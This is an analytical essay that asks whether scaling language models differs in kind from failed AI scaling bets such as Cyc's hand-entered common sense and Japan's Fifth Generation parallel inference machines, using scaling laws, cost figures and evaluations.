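# Whether Scaling Language Models Differs in Kind from Earlier Failed AI Scaling Bets

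## What a scaling bet is and what would make one different in kind

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and is then usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Several of the companies that build these models expect them to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, and expect to get there largely by spending more on training. A scaling bet is the claim that an existing AI method will reach general intelligence if it gets much more of one or a few inputs. Since the 1950s, AI researchers have made such bets at various times on hand-written rules, faster machines, data and computing power, and none of the bets made before language models produced AGI.

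Researchers disagree about whether the present bet is one more of these. Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, describes the similarity in *Likewise! AI Presumption*, published in Communications of the ACM. The people who built expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to problems in one field, had facts and logic working in narrow domains. They assumed that getting from there to machine intelligence was "just a matter of scaling up". It wasn't, and they had to patch their programs with probabilities, common-sense extensions and other devices. Hill argues that builders of language models, who now have text and statistical prediction working, are making the same assumption and are already patching with tuning and human feedback. Sceptics also compare language models with Cyc, a four-decade project to write common sense into a computer by hand,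 and say that language models repeat both expert systems and Cyc at far greater cost.

Defenders answer that nobody who built an expert system could say beforehand how much another thousand rules would improve it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview that companies readily scaled up the basic training of language models because it was "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". More data and computing power would give a better model, whereas money spent on open-ended research might give nothing. If that is right, language models are the first AI method whose returns to scale somebody measured in advance, and we may learn little about them from the older failures.

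### What grows when a system scales

An expert system keeps two things apart, as Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, explains: a store of rules taken from human experts, and an inference engine, the general program that applies them. A rule in a system for diagnosing cars might read:

> IF the starter motor does not turn AND the headlights are dim, THEN the battery is probably flat.

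The engine can work forward from known facts to the conclusions the rules allow, or backward from a suspected fault to the facts that would confirm it. Either way, the system has only the knowledge that somebody wrote down. Scaling it up means writing more rules, and each rule takes time from both an expert and the engineer who questions the expert.

A language model contains no such list. Its developers cut text into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model predicts each token in turn across a very large body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The neural-network researcher Yann LeCun puts the training text of a typical large model at about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes, according to Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang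 con người*. He uses the figure to argue against the bet. By his estimate, a four-year-old has already taken in nearly 100 terabytes through the eyes alone, so text is a poor source for learning how the physical world behaves.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training or running a model. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives rough figures of 4 × 10²¹ operations for OpenAI's GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Each model after GPT-2 used about 70 times as much compute as the one before.

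Loss is the average error of a model's predictions, and lower is better. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern describes what a model learns as its loss falls, measured in bits per character of text. A program that guesses blindly among the 256 possible values of a character has a loss of 8 bits, since 2⁸ is 256. Learning how often each letter and space occurs brings the loss to about 5. Learning which words exist brings it to between 3 and 4, and learning which words tend to appear together brings it a little under 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. People who predict text one character at a time score about 0.7.

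The late improvements in loss are tiny but require large gains in ability. Gwern's example is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "he", or "she", likes sweet things. A model that always picks the right pronoun beats one that picks at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. The argument linking text prediction to general intelligence is that once a model has learned spelling and grammar, its remaining errors are about causes, intentions and facts, so it can lower its loss further only by getting better at those. Gwern noted that this might fail because the world might not hold enough text, or because the model might keep learning surface facts and never need to reason. But GPT-3's results persuaded Gwern that the argument was working in practice.

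A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of model size, data or compute, and defenders of scaling are referring to it when they speak of measured returns. Those returns can still be poor. Ord remarks that in any other field, having to multiply resources by 70 for each visible improvement would count as proof that a method was failing to scale. There is also a gap between what the formula predicts and what the bet promises. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the method, argues in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that predicting words is different from comprehension, and that the so-called laws are observed regularities that may stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably did.

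Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that the claim that error falls along a particular curve as compute rises is falsifiable, but the claim that new cognitive abilities appear as error falls is not, because it doesn't specify which abilities or when. Gwern conceded as much in 2020 by answering "I don't know" to the question of what a further drop in loss would bring. So this bet looks new because loss can be forecast, but the step from loss to AGI still rests on argument.

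### Three claims that go by one name

People who argue about scaling often conflate three claims, each of which could be true while another is false. Descriptive names for these claims are safer than "strong" and "weak", which mean different things to different writers. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use "weak" for the hypothesis that error falls with scale, while Gwern uses it for the view, ascribed to the laboratory DeepMind, that researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece before scaling each one.

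The **scale-alone** claim is that the existing recipe will reach AGI with only larger models, more data and more compute. Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote in May 2022 that "The Game is Over!" and that what remained was to make the models bigger, safer and more efficient. Marcus quotes him and directs most of his criticism at this claim, which many others have also criticized. Sutskever, who did as much as anyone to bring about the scaling of GPT models, told Patel that he does not believe another hundredfold increase would transform everything. He said that pretraining data is finite and that the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

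**Scale with additions** means that scaling produces most of the progress and a few further techniques supply the rest. Some of these techniques are already in use. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), lists training on human feedback, which turned language models into chatbots in 2022, and the practice, from 2024, of letting a model write out intermediate steps and spend more compute on each answer. It is hard to say how large an addition can be before it becomes a new method. Alexander pictures AI methods as a family tree and asks how recent an ancestor AGI will share with today's models. By his account, LeCun expects AGI to come from deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) but not from language models, and Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

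A method can reasonably be counted as an addition to language model scaling, rather than a replacement for it, if the pretrained model stays at the core of the system. Rewarding such a model for correct answers to mathematics problems is an addition by this test. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), proposed a replacement in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He called for agents that learn continually from the consequences of their own actions, and he rejected Patel's suggestion that a language model could be their starting point.

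The additions claim is harder to refute than the scale-alone claim, because when the returns on one input flatten, its holder can name another. Sutskever himself finds the word "scaling" ambiguous once laboratories move from pretraining to reinforcement learning. In an interview with Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, Patel observed that pretraining had public trends across many orders of magnitude of compute, while reinforcement learning has no publicly known scaling law, and asked what the hypothesis is now. Amodei answered that he holds the same one as in 2017, which he called the "Big Blob of Compute" and which was never about language models in particular. His position may be consistent, but it also means that trouble with any one input would not refute him. Such a claim is a bet only if its holder names the inputs and says what result would count as losing.

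**Useful without AGI.** Language models may keep improving with scale and earning money without ever becoming generally intelligent. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, argues that better models are not a sign that the underlying design leads to human-like intelligence. Something similar happened with expert systems on a smaller scale. Senator records that rule processing survived as a feature of database software, including Oracle's, long after the companies that sold it as AI had gone. This claim is not a scaling bet by the definition above, because it includes no promise of AGI. It matters because people cite commercial success as evidence for the two claims that do.

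The same confusion affects surveys. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of 475 researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. The result, published in March 2025, plainly goes against scale alone. How far it goes against scale with additions depends on what each respondent counted as a current approach, and training models to reason was already current by then. The result is also ambiguous because definitions of AGI vary. One posted on the blog Astral Codex Ten requires only that AI can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, a lower bar than doing nearly all intellectual work.

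Alexander uses Lindy's law to argue that the line between additions and new methods matters less than sceptics suppose. The law is a rule of thumb that the remaining wait for something is about as long as the time already spent waiting. In its usual form, it gives a one-in-four chance that the wait ends within a third of the time elapsed. The transformer, the network design behind language models, dates from 2017, nine years before he wrote, so he puts a 25 per cent chance on an equally large advance within three years. For an advance on the scale of deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he gives the same chance within five years. Each estimate rests on a single interval, and the argument assumes that one more advance of that size would be enough to reach AGI. Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns when AGI will arrive and leaves open whether the language-model bet is sound.

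### The test

Resemblance between two bets proves little by itself. Hill acknowledges that her comparison concerns scientists' attitudes and talk, and that past overconfidence does not show that present efforts will fail. A better test is to identify why the past bet failed and check whether the same cause is present in the new one. The new bet differs in kind if that cause is absent, and only in degree if it is present but weaker.

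One possible difference in kind is how the system acquires knowledge. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Marcus and Douglas Lenat, the founder of Cyc, treat Cyc and language models as opposites. Cyc's staff identified each useful axiom and wrote it in formal logic by hand, whereas a language model's training on text is automatic and fast. If the labour of hand entry held Cyc back, language models don't have that problem and the difference is one of kind. Sutton would describe the problem more broadly. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he held that general methods which exploit growing computation end up beating those that build in human knowledge. Although many people read the essay as a case for scaling language models, Sutton told Patel that these models exploit computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and that systems which learn from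 experience may overtake them once the text of the internet runs out. If Cyc's problem was dependence on what people already know, language models still have it, in a weaker form.

Whether scaling language models differs in kind therefore depends on how one describes the cause of the earlier failure, and we should choose the description that explains why the older bet stopped where it did. Expert systems ran short of engineers' hours long before their builders ran out of human knowledge to write down, which favours the narrow description of that failure. Sutton's broader description is a prediction about where language models will stop, and it could be correct even though it explains the earlier failure less well.

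Different kinds of system can also share a symptom. Expert systems were brittle, meaning that they failed abruptly on cases outside their rules, but neural networks with no hand-written rules can be brittle too. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus recalled training small neural networks in 1998 to return whatever number they received. He trained them only on even numbers in binary form, which end in 0. The networks handled some new even numbers but failed on odd numbers, which end in 1. The absence of hand-written rules in a language model therefore does not settle whether it is brittle, and one has to look at how each kind of system fails.

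Most past bets also failed for more than one reason. Senator's list of problems with expert systems includes brittleness, lack of common sense, inability to learn, trouble with uncertain information and expensive upkeep. A new method can differ in kind on one of these problems and in degree on another, and a method that has none of them may still fail for a new reason.

The test also matters for forecasting. Forecasters take the base rate for a new case from a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and the choice of class can determine the forecast. A past failure deserves less weight if its cause is missing now. Failed AI methods are also only one possible reference class. EconoFact compares the present boom with railways and the internet, which disappointed in the short run but brought sizeable returns later.

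Defenders of the language-model bet say three of its features are new. Scaling laws let a developer forecast a larger model's loss before training it. The model learns from text, so nobody has to enter its knowledge rule by rule. Learning also transfers broadly, so what a model learns on one task improves its performance on others.

Sceptics answer that language models resemble expert systems in three ways. Language models hallucinate, making fluent, confident statements that are false, much as expert systems gave unreliable answers at the edge of their rules. Useful human text is limited, as experts' time was. Investment has also outpaced results again. The expert-systems boom, which ended in a collapse of funding, drew about $1 billion a year in 1985, while corporate investment in AI of all kinds exceeded $252 billion in 2024, by Senator's figures.

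## Cyc: common sense entered by hand

Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas, and continued it at his own company, Cycorp, until he died in 2023. His bet was close to claiming that scale alone would be enough, with hand-written knowledge as the thing to scale. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd wrote in *CYC* (1985) that AI researchers had for years understood enough about representing facts and reasoning from them, "but no one has sat down and done it". In 1991 Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, called the underlying belief the "Knowledge Is All There Is Hypothesis". It holds that intelligent behaviour doesn't require a sophisticated, undiscovered control mechanism.

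### Why Lenat made the bet

Lenat had already written two programs for making discoveries, and both had stopped finding anything interesting. The first was AM, short for Automated Mathematician, which he built for his doctorate in the 1970s. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, rules of thumb for finding and judging new concepts. One heuristic was to generalize a concept that turned out to have very few examples. AM gave each available task a priority and always worked on the one with the highest. It arrived at the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes), although Lenat watched the runs and supplied the familiar names. Then its results became trivial, and it halted with a warning that no remaining task had a priority above 200.

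Lenat thought AM stopped because it could not write new heuristics and had used up the ones it started with. By his count, a typical discovery drew on about two dozen heuristics, and a typical heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries, so AM would make roughly as many discoveries as it had heuristics. When he added more heuristics by hand, AM produced a few more results and stopped again. Outsiders had trouble checking any of this because Lenat never published the code. Ritchie and Hanna argued in 1984 that he had also documented AM badly and probably misdescribed how it chose its tasks.

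Lenat's second program, EURISKO, could create and revise heuristics as well as concepts. He used it to prepare for a 1981 tournament of the space-war game Traveller, in which each player designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. After many simulated battles, he entered 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons. A typical opponent had about 20 large ships. Lenat won, and he won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. But he had gone through EURISKO's output every morning, deleting bad heuristics and adding others, and he gave himself 60 per cent of the credit. EURISKO eventually stopped making progress too, because its new heuristics came from a fixed set of heuristics about heuristics, each good for only a dozen or so uses.

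People don't seem to run out in this way. Lenat thought this was because they fall back on general knowledge, and on analogies with unrelated fields, when their specialised knowledge fails. Lenat and colleagues give the example of a doctor who is stuck on a case, starts to think of the disease as an enemy in combat, and considers how to contain it, which requires knowing something about warfare. They believed that machine learning, automatic programming and language understanding had all failed to scale up because they lacked the same broad knowledge. People learn new things by relating them to what they already know, so a program that starts with almost no knowledge will learn almost nothing. Lenat (1995) recalled deciding in the early 1980s that the only solution was to "prime the pump" by writing a million axioms by hand. After that, Cyc was to learn by reading, and later by running its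 own experiments.

The evidence for this conclusion was thin. AM and EURISKO showed that a fixed set of heuristics eventually stops producing discoveries. But neither program had common sense, so they could not show that common sense would keep a discovery program going.

### How Cyc works

If somebody enters the reddish spots on a rusty car into a program for diagnosing skin diseases, the program may return measles. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper about Cyc, attributes the brittleness of expert systems mainly to missing everyday knowledge, such as the fact that inanimate objects don't get diseases. In a simplified form of Cyc's logical language, the missing knowledge might look like this:

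```
(isa Car27 Automobile)
(genls Automobile InanimateObject)
(implies (isa ?X InanimateObject)
         (not (hasDisease ?X)))
```

The first assertion classifies a particular car, Car27, as an automobile, and the second classifies every automobile as an inanimate object. The third is a rule that if anything, ?X, is an inanimate object, then it has no disease. An inference engine derives from the first two that Car27 is an inanimate object, then substitutes Car27 for ?X in the rule and derives that Car27 has no disease. It can list the three assertions as its reasons, and the same rule will block a diagnosis for a teapot or a statue. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees with Lenat that useful AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge, and writes that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised this way of supplying it.

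Lenat and colleagues also gave an example of general knowledge repairing a specialist rule. Suppose a medical expert system has the rule that if a doctor asks "Do you have x?" and the patient answers yes, then the patient has x. People find the rule sensible because they know about doctors, patients and questions, but in the program those words are arbitrary labels. The program's author must think of every exception, such as a patient who conceals a family history of insanity, and add it by hand. In Cyc, the author would link the doctor's question to a general concept of querying, which falls under communicating and remembering. Those concepts have conditions: the listener understands the message, the speaker wants to convey it, and the memory is accurate. Cyc would find exceptions by negating each condition. The patient may have misunderstood the question, not wanted to tell the truth, or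 misremembered.

All this depends on somebody having entered the general concepts, which took a lot of work even for short texts. In one of the team's examples, just two sentences long, Napoleon died on St Helena and Wellington was saddened. A reader sees at once that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. To infer this, Cyc needs assertions that people react only to events they are conscious of, and that they can be conscious of an event only if they are alive and witness it or hear of it. To explain why the news would reach Wellington, the team added that famous people's doings become widely known, especially to their rivals. To explain that, they drew up a tree of human goals, with self-preservation and emotional well-being near the top. They recognised that each explanation could call for another, but reported that the regress soon ended in basic facts about motivation,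 economics and everyday physics.

### The forecast and the outcome

The 1985 plan was to encode about 400 articles of different types from a one-volume encyclopedia. Between 10 and 50 lightly trained staff would then add the other 30,000 or so, mostly by copying the entry for a similar article and editing it. At one paragraph per person per day, they would need about 150 person-years. In 1986 Lenat estimated that all of Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years.

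Later forecasts kept the same shape while the dates moved. Liu, in *Cyc*, a 2025 history of the project, collects many of them.

| Year | State of Cyc | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | First encyclopedia articles | Encyclopedia finished by about 1993 |
| 1990 | About 1 million assertions | Pump primed by 1995 |
| 1995 | About 1 million assertions, re-entered in a new language | Learning by reading and discovery within ten years |
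| 2001 | About 1.5 million assertions | 100 million assertions by 2007, and all that people collectively know by 2011 |
| 2015 | About 15 million assertions | Pump already 95 per cent primed |

In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* quoted Lenat on "the doneness of Cyc". He said most of the knowledge still to be added was specialist, in fields such as finance or oncology. Liu puts the project's totals at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) refers to tens of millions of rules, which is consistent with Liu's count of assertions. But Cyc did not begin to teach itself. Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes Liu's verdict that Lenat repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough and "it never came".

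Lenat therefore got twice the labour he had asked for in 1986 and about 120 times as many rules. The comparison is loose, since many assertions are simple facts rather than rules and his estimate was only a minimum. Even so, Cyc reached its planned size, so being cut off early does not explain its failure.

Thirty million assertions in 2,000 person-years is 15,000 per person-year. With 2,000 working hours in a year, that is one every eight minutes, costing nearly $7 each. The abstract of Lenat's 1995 article, also called *CYC*, gives an earlier figure of about a million hand-made axioms in 100 person-years, or one every twelve minutes.

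### Why the take-off never came

The first possible cause of Cyc's failure is labour. Cyc's input grew only when people worked on it, and at the average rate, the 100 million assertions that Lenat expected by 2007 would take another 4,700 person-years. Lenat planned for each new entry to take less work than the last, first because staff would have more entries to copy from, then because Cyc would suggest analogies, and finally because it would read. If this had worked, output per person-year would have risen sharply, but it rose by only half between the 1995 figure and the final total.

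Liu's cost figures are more favourable to Lenat, with the price of an assertion falling from about $5 in 1990–2010 to about $0.70 after 2015. Both prices are below the average implied by the project's totals, so the split is rough. Liu suggests that the later assertions may have been easier because they were written for particular customers. Business rules that a client has already written down are quicker to formalise than the unspoken knowledge needed to understand a sentence about Wellington. Liu adds that costs fall with practice in most industries anyway.

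Cyc grew slowly because people had to enter its assertions by hand, but that can't fully explain why it failed, since the project exceeded the amount of work Lenat had said it would need. Either common sense is far larger than he thought, in which case more labour might still have succeeded, or accumulating assertions does not produce a system that learns. Pretraining removes the first problem because it doesn't depend on manual entry. The second would be more troubling for language models, since their developers also expect general ability to come from accumulating a large amount of knowledge.

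There is good reason, though, not to apply that worry directly to language models. Lenat thought knowledge had to come before learning because ordinary sentences are ambiguous, and he wrote in 1995 that statistics about which words occur together would not resolve them. He argued that choosing the right meaning of "pen" goes from impossible to trivial once a system has a few facts about boxes and pens. He dismissed the idea that a large model would learn by itself, given enough data and computing power, as a hope for a free lunch. Language models have since learned from text alone to interpret many such sentences. By about 2001, Cyc could turn its assertions into stiff English, but the work of turning free English into assertions, which reading requires, was still unfinished when Liu wrote. At least for language, Lenat was wrong that a person had to supply the starting knowledge. Cyc's expected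 take-off depended on this theory, so its failure is weak evidence against language models, which do not depend on it.

The project also had no measured relation between the number of assertions and what Cyc could do. Most of the many measures in the 1985 plan concerned input: how fast staff entered knowledge, how often they had to extend the language, and how many new common-sense concepts each article required. That last number was in the dozens in autumn 1985, and Lenat and colleagues guessed that it would settle at about one new concept for every ten articles, which was a testable prediction. By 1990, however, the team had shifted its attention from what encyclopedias contain to what their writers leave out, so the original test was no longer relevant.

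One measure in the plan did concern ability: how much other programs improved when connected to Cyc. If they failed to improve, Lenat and colleagues wrote, Cyc might not yet have passed the "knee of the curve". But nobody had plotted a curve. When the team later estimated how much knowledge would be enough, they used rough multiplication. The computer scientist Alan Kay multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts per article. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, multiplied 200,000 waking hours of childhood and youth by four new concepts an hour. Both results were near a million concepts, but neither calculation was evidence of what a machine with a million concepts could do. Lenat could therefore interpret every disappointing result as a sign that Cyc needed more knowledge.

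The number of assertions would have been a poor measure of Cyc's scale in any case. To record which of 10,000 biological groups exclude one another, someone could write up to 50 million statements like "no mouse is a moose", more than Cyc has ever contained. They could instead write one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is known to include the other. Good ontologists make a knowledge base smaller by replacing many assertions with rules like this. Cyc had no equivalent even of the scaling laws for language models' loss.

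Liu reports that Cyc also never performed on a public benchmark, and that most publications about it described ways of entering knowledge. Marcus, who later defended Cyc alongside Lenat, wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis in 2015 that outsiders could hardly tell what the project had accomplished. Benchmark results might have shown much sooner that Cyc was not becoming more capable, and their absence helps explain how a ten-year plan lasted forty years. Anyone can test a language model and publish the score, so a comparable stall would be much harder to hide.

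### What Cyc's defenders claim

The best argument for Cyc is the expressiveness of its language. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* compares "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother", which have the same grammar but different logic. The first means that one person is king of every Swede, and the second that each Swede has a mother, usually a different one. A logic with variables can express this difference. Lenat and Marcus also want a reasoner to handle nested attitudes, such as what Ukraine hopes the United States believes about Putin's plans. It should withdraw a conclusion when new information undermines it, and keep track of contexts, since a statement can be true in one period or belief system and false in another.

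Inference in such an expressive language is very slow, so most builders of symbolic systems settle for a simpler one. Cyc's developers instead wrote more than 1,100 specialised inference engines, each fast on a narrow type of problem, which share their partial results. By 2010 they had switched off the most general engine because Cyc ran faster without it. With this approach, Cyc's language can express statements whose consequences its engines will never derive. The engines also added to the manual work, because when Cyc took too long over a problem, staff would ask a human expert for the shortcut and write it in. The project began from the belief that only knowledge was missing, but it came to rely on many additions as well as scale.

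Lenat and Marcus list sixteen abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, including explanation, analogy and a working model of what other people know. They argue that language models fall short on many of these because they are trained to be plausible, whereas Cyc can show every step of an argument and where each premise came from. They report that ChatGPT correctly said that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

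The point about traceable reasoning is sound and still matters wherever somebody must check an answer, but the comparison of the two systems is weak. Mistakes by a 2023 chatbot are poor evidence about current models. A founder of Cyc helped write the list of abilities, and describing what a system can represent is no substitute for testing it on questions chosen by somebody else. Lenat and Marcus also conclude that a trustworthy general AI will need to combine the two approaches. That may be right, but it means giving up the original bet that Cyc would learn to read by its own means.

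Other defenders point to Cyc's legacy. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later at Google, credits it with techniques for reasoning at scale, representing context and organising hierarchies that now affect most people's lives. Cyc also had customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and get a list of candidates for a study, with reasons. Lenat said in 2019 that this project needed about 120,000 new assertions, but that about 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used in answering were already in the system. If so, knowledge entered for one purpose was useful for another, much as he had hoped. The figure is his own, however, and Liu judges that Cyc's known commercial uses involved standard methods that larger software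 companies also sold. These uses support the claim that Cyc was useful without achieving AGI.

The missing evidence did not emerge after Lenat's death. In a history that was circulating by April 2025, Liu found no sign that Cyc had general intelligence or was teaching itself. Cycorp is a private company that took most of its technical documentation offline around 2015, so its silence is weaker evidence than a published failure would be. But it sells reasoning software, so it would have had a strong commercial reason to show customers a system that had learned to read.

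## Japan's Fifth Generation project: faster inference machines

In April 1982, two years before Lenat began Cyc, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project to build computers that would reason faster. The project ran until March 1993. Engineers on loan from Japanese electronics companies did much of the work at a new research centre in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). The first four generations of computers differed in their components, beginning with vacuum tubes and then transistors, but the fifth was to differ in its main job, which ICOT's *Aim of the Project* gives as "logical inference using knowledgebases".

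Lenat believed that programs could already reason well enough but lacked knowledge. ICOT's planners expected reasoning over large bodies of knowledge to need far more computing power than existing machines had, and expected to get that power from many processors working in parallel.

It is less clear how much the planners promised. Creative Computing (1984), an American magazine, said that the problems of putting human knowledge into machine form were "to disappear". ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said in 1992 that such hopes came from a conference held a year before the project began. By the time it started, the planners had dropped machine translation from its goals, because nobody could complete a highly intelligent system in ten years, and had decided to build the underlying technology first. So the claim that faster inference would produce general intelligence was more part of the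 project's public image than of its plan, in which speed was a necessary first step.

### One logical inference

A logic program consists of facts and rules, and running it means trying to prove something from them. Here is a short one in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language:

```
parent(anna, ben).
parent(ben, carla).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines state that Anna is a parent of Ben and Ben is a parent of Carla. The third line is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z.

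To check whether Anna is Carla's grandparent, the machine matches the question to the left side of the rule, with Anna as X and Carla as Z. It then replaces the question with two smaller ones, whether Anna is a parent of some Y and whether that Y is a parent of Carla. This replacement is one logical inference. Two more inferences, each matching a question to a fact, complete the proof.

Engineers rated inference machines in logical inferences per second (LIPS). ICOT's goal was 100 million LIPS. At that speed a machine could answer the question about Anna 33 million times a second, but every answer would come from the same three lines. LIPS measures how fast a machine reasons, regardless of what it reasons about or how useful its conclusions are.

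### The target and the speed reached

*R&D History of the FGCS Project* describes three stages in ICOT's work toward the target. ICOT worked first on machines that performed one inference at a time, then on parallel machines, and finally on parallel software and applications. The final machines, called parallel inference machines or PIMs, came in five designs with special circuits for logic. For example, each item in a PIM's memory carried a tag that identified it as a number, a list or some other type, so the processor didn't have to work out the type itself. The PIMs ran KL1, a parallel logic programming language that ICOT had designed, and PIMOS, an operating system that ICOT's engineers wrote entirely in KL1.

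ICOT's 1992 demonstration booklet, *Parallel Inference System*, rates a single processor at 300,000 to 600,000 inferences per second and the largest machine, with 512 processors, at about 250 million. Both figures come from a tiny program that joins two lists by moving one item at a time. Each inference took the equivalent of about 14 ordinary machine instructions.

Outside evaluators gave lower figures that still met the goal. In *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993), the expert-systems pioneer Feigenbaum and his coauthor Howard Shrobe reported 150 million LIPS, within the planned range. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (1992), Tarnlund gave about 100 million and judged that ICOT had "more than reached" its target, but he warned that these "may not quite be the original LIPS". One reason may be that a step in KL1 involves less bookkeeping than a step in Prolog. When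 a rule leads nowhere, Prolog goes back and tries another, whereas KL1 commits to one applicable rule.

In *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, Ishikawa (1993) puts the investment at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. That is twice what Cyc cost over forty years, before adjusting for inflation.

### What the machines were used for

ICOT's closing conference in June 1992 had more than twenty demonstrations, including programs for designing chips, comparing protein sequences and reasoning about legal cases. According to Feigenbaum, the applications never got beyond demonstrations. Two of the programs show where speed helped and where it didn't.

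The first was MGTP, a theorem-proving program. ICOT reported that it ran 220 times as fast on 256 processors as on one, which is 86 per cent of the normal maximum speed-up. Uchida (1994) records in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* that MGTP later settled some open problems about quasigroups, so faster inference did produce new mathematics here. A quasigroup is a set with an operation whose table contains every element exactly once in each row and column.

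The second, HELIC-II, took the facts of a criminal case and worked out the possible judgments from a collection of past cases and the rules of the penal code. Uchida considered it a success and wanted it to simulate a debate between prosecutor and defence lawyer. That required describing many more cases and rules, with help from legal experts. He found this collaboration harder to arrange than the one with biologists, because the "culture gap" between computing and law was wider, and said the ultimate goal was still very far away.

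The axioms of a quasigroup fit on a few lines, so MGTP lacked only time to search. HELIC-II also lacked knowledge, which people had to enter by hand, as they did for Cyc, and even a thousandfold speedup in inference would not have added cases to HELIC-II's collection.

Extra speed can help surprisingly little even when a program lacks only search time. If every step of a proof offers ten choices, searching one step further takes ten times the work, so a machine 220 times as fast can search only two steps further in the same time. With two choices per step, it can search seven steps further. Hervé Gallaire, who had set up a European research centre with similar aims to ICOT's, admired ICOT's theorem provers. But in *Report on FGCS Project* (1992), he expressed reservations about relying on them, because parallelism "cannot be the answer to all difficult problems".

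### Why speed did not bring ability

ICOT had better measurements than Cyc. Its engineers could add processors to a machine and plot how much faster a program ran, and for several programs the result was close to a straight line. This gave them a dependable relation between hardware and speed, but nobody had shown whether a program that made ten times as many inferences per second would translate a sentence or argue a case any better, or by how much.

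The project therefore shows that a measured quantity can improve steadily with little progress towards the ability that people hope it will bring. This weakens any argument that the language-model bet is sound merely because its developers can forecast a number, since an accurate forecast can concern the wrong quantity. But LIPS is not equivalent to loss, the quantity that language models improve. LIPS, like compute, counts operations, whereas loss at least reflects how well a model performs a task.

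Gallaire suggested that ICOT try its technology on an ordinary application such as a payroll package, using rules to adapt it to each customer, and compare its performance, running costs and development time. This would have shown how much the approach was worth to a user. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had followed the project from the start, concluded that ICOT had shown its approach to be practical but had not shown its "conclusive superiority". He thought this was mainly because ICOT had developed its applications in an artificial setting, and that people who needed the applications should have developed them.

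ICOT hardly had time for a fair test. Shapiro accepted that its researchers had only a short period for applications once the hardware and basic software existed. *Report on ICOT*, another of the 1992 evaluations, notes that the PIMs were so new that there had been little opportunity to experiment with them. The 1992 results alone do not rule out that a few more years of work would have produced useful abilities. But ICOT gave its software away, and logic programs have not become generally intelligent on the far faster computers available since then.

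### How ordinary computers overtook the PIMs

ICOT released its major software free of charge in 1992, but the parallel programs ran only on a PIM, which also made ICOT's results hard to check. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, believed several of ICOT's claims but considered them unproven to the world outside Japan. MITI therefore paid for a two-year follow-on project to move the software to ordinary machines. Its main product was KLIC, which translated KL1 programs into C, which almost any computer could run.

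Uchida reports how fast the first version of KLIC, released in November 1993, ran on two commercial workstations. The PIM figures below are from the 1992 booklet.

| Machine | Processors | Inferences per second |
|---|---|---|
| One PIM processor | 1 | 300,000 to 600,000 |
| Largest PIM | 512 | about 250 million |
| Sun SPARCstation 10 | 1 | 2 million |
| DEC Alpha workstation | 1 | 3.7 million |

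A general-purpose processor was thus between three and twelve times as fast as one ICOT had designed for logic. In theory, about 70 of the DEC machines would have matched all 512 processors of the largest PIM. The comparison somewhat favours the workstations, because the first version of KLIC ran on a single processor and did not have to coordinate several. Still, ICOT's special-purpose circuits had lost their advantage within a year and a half of the closing conference.

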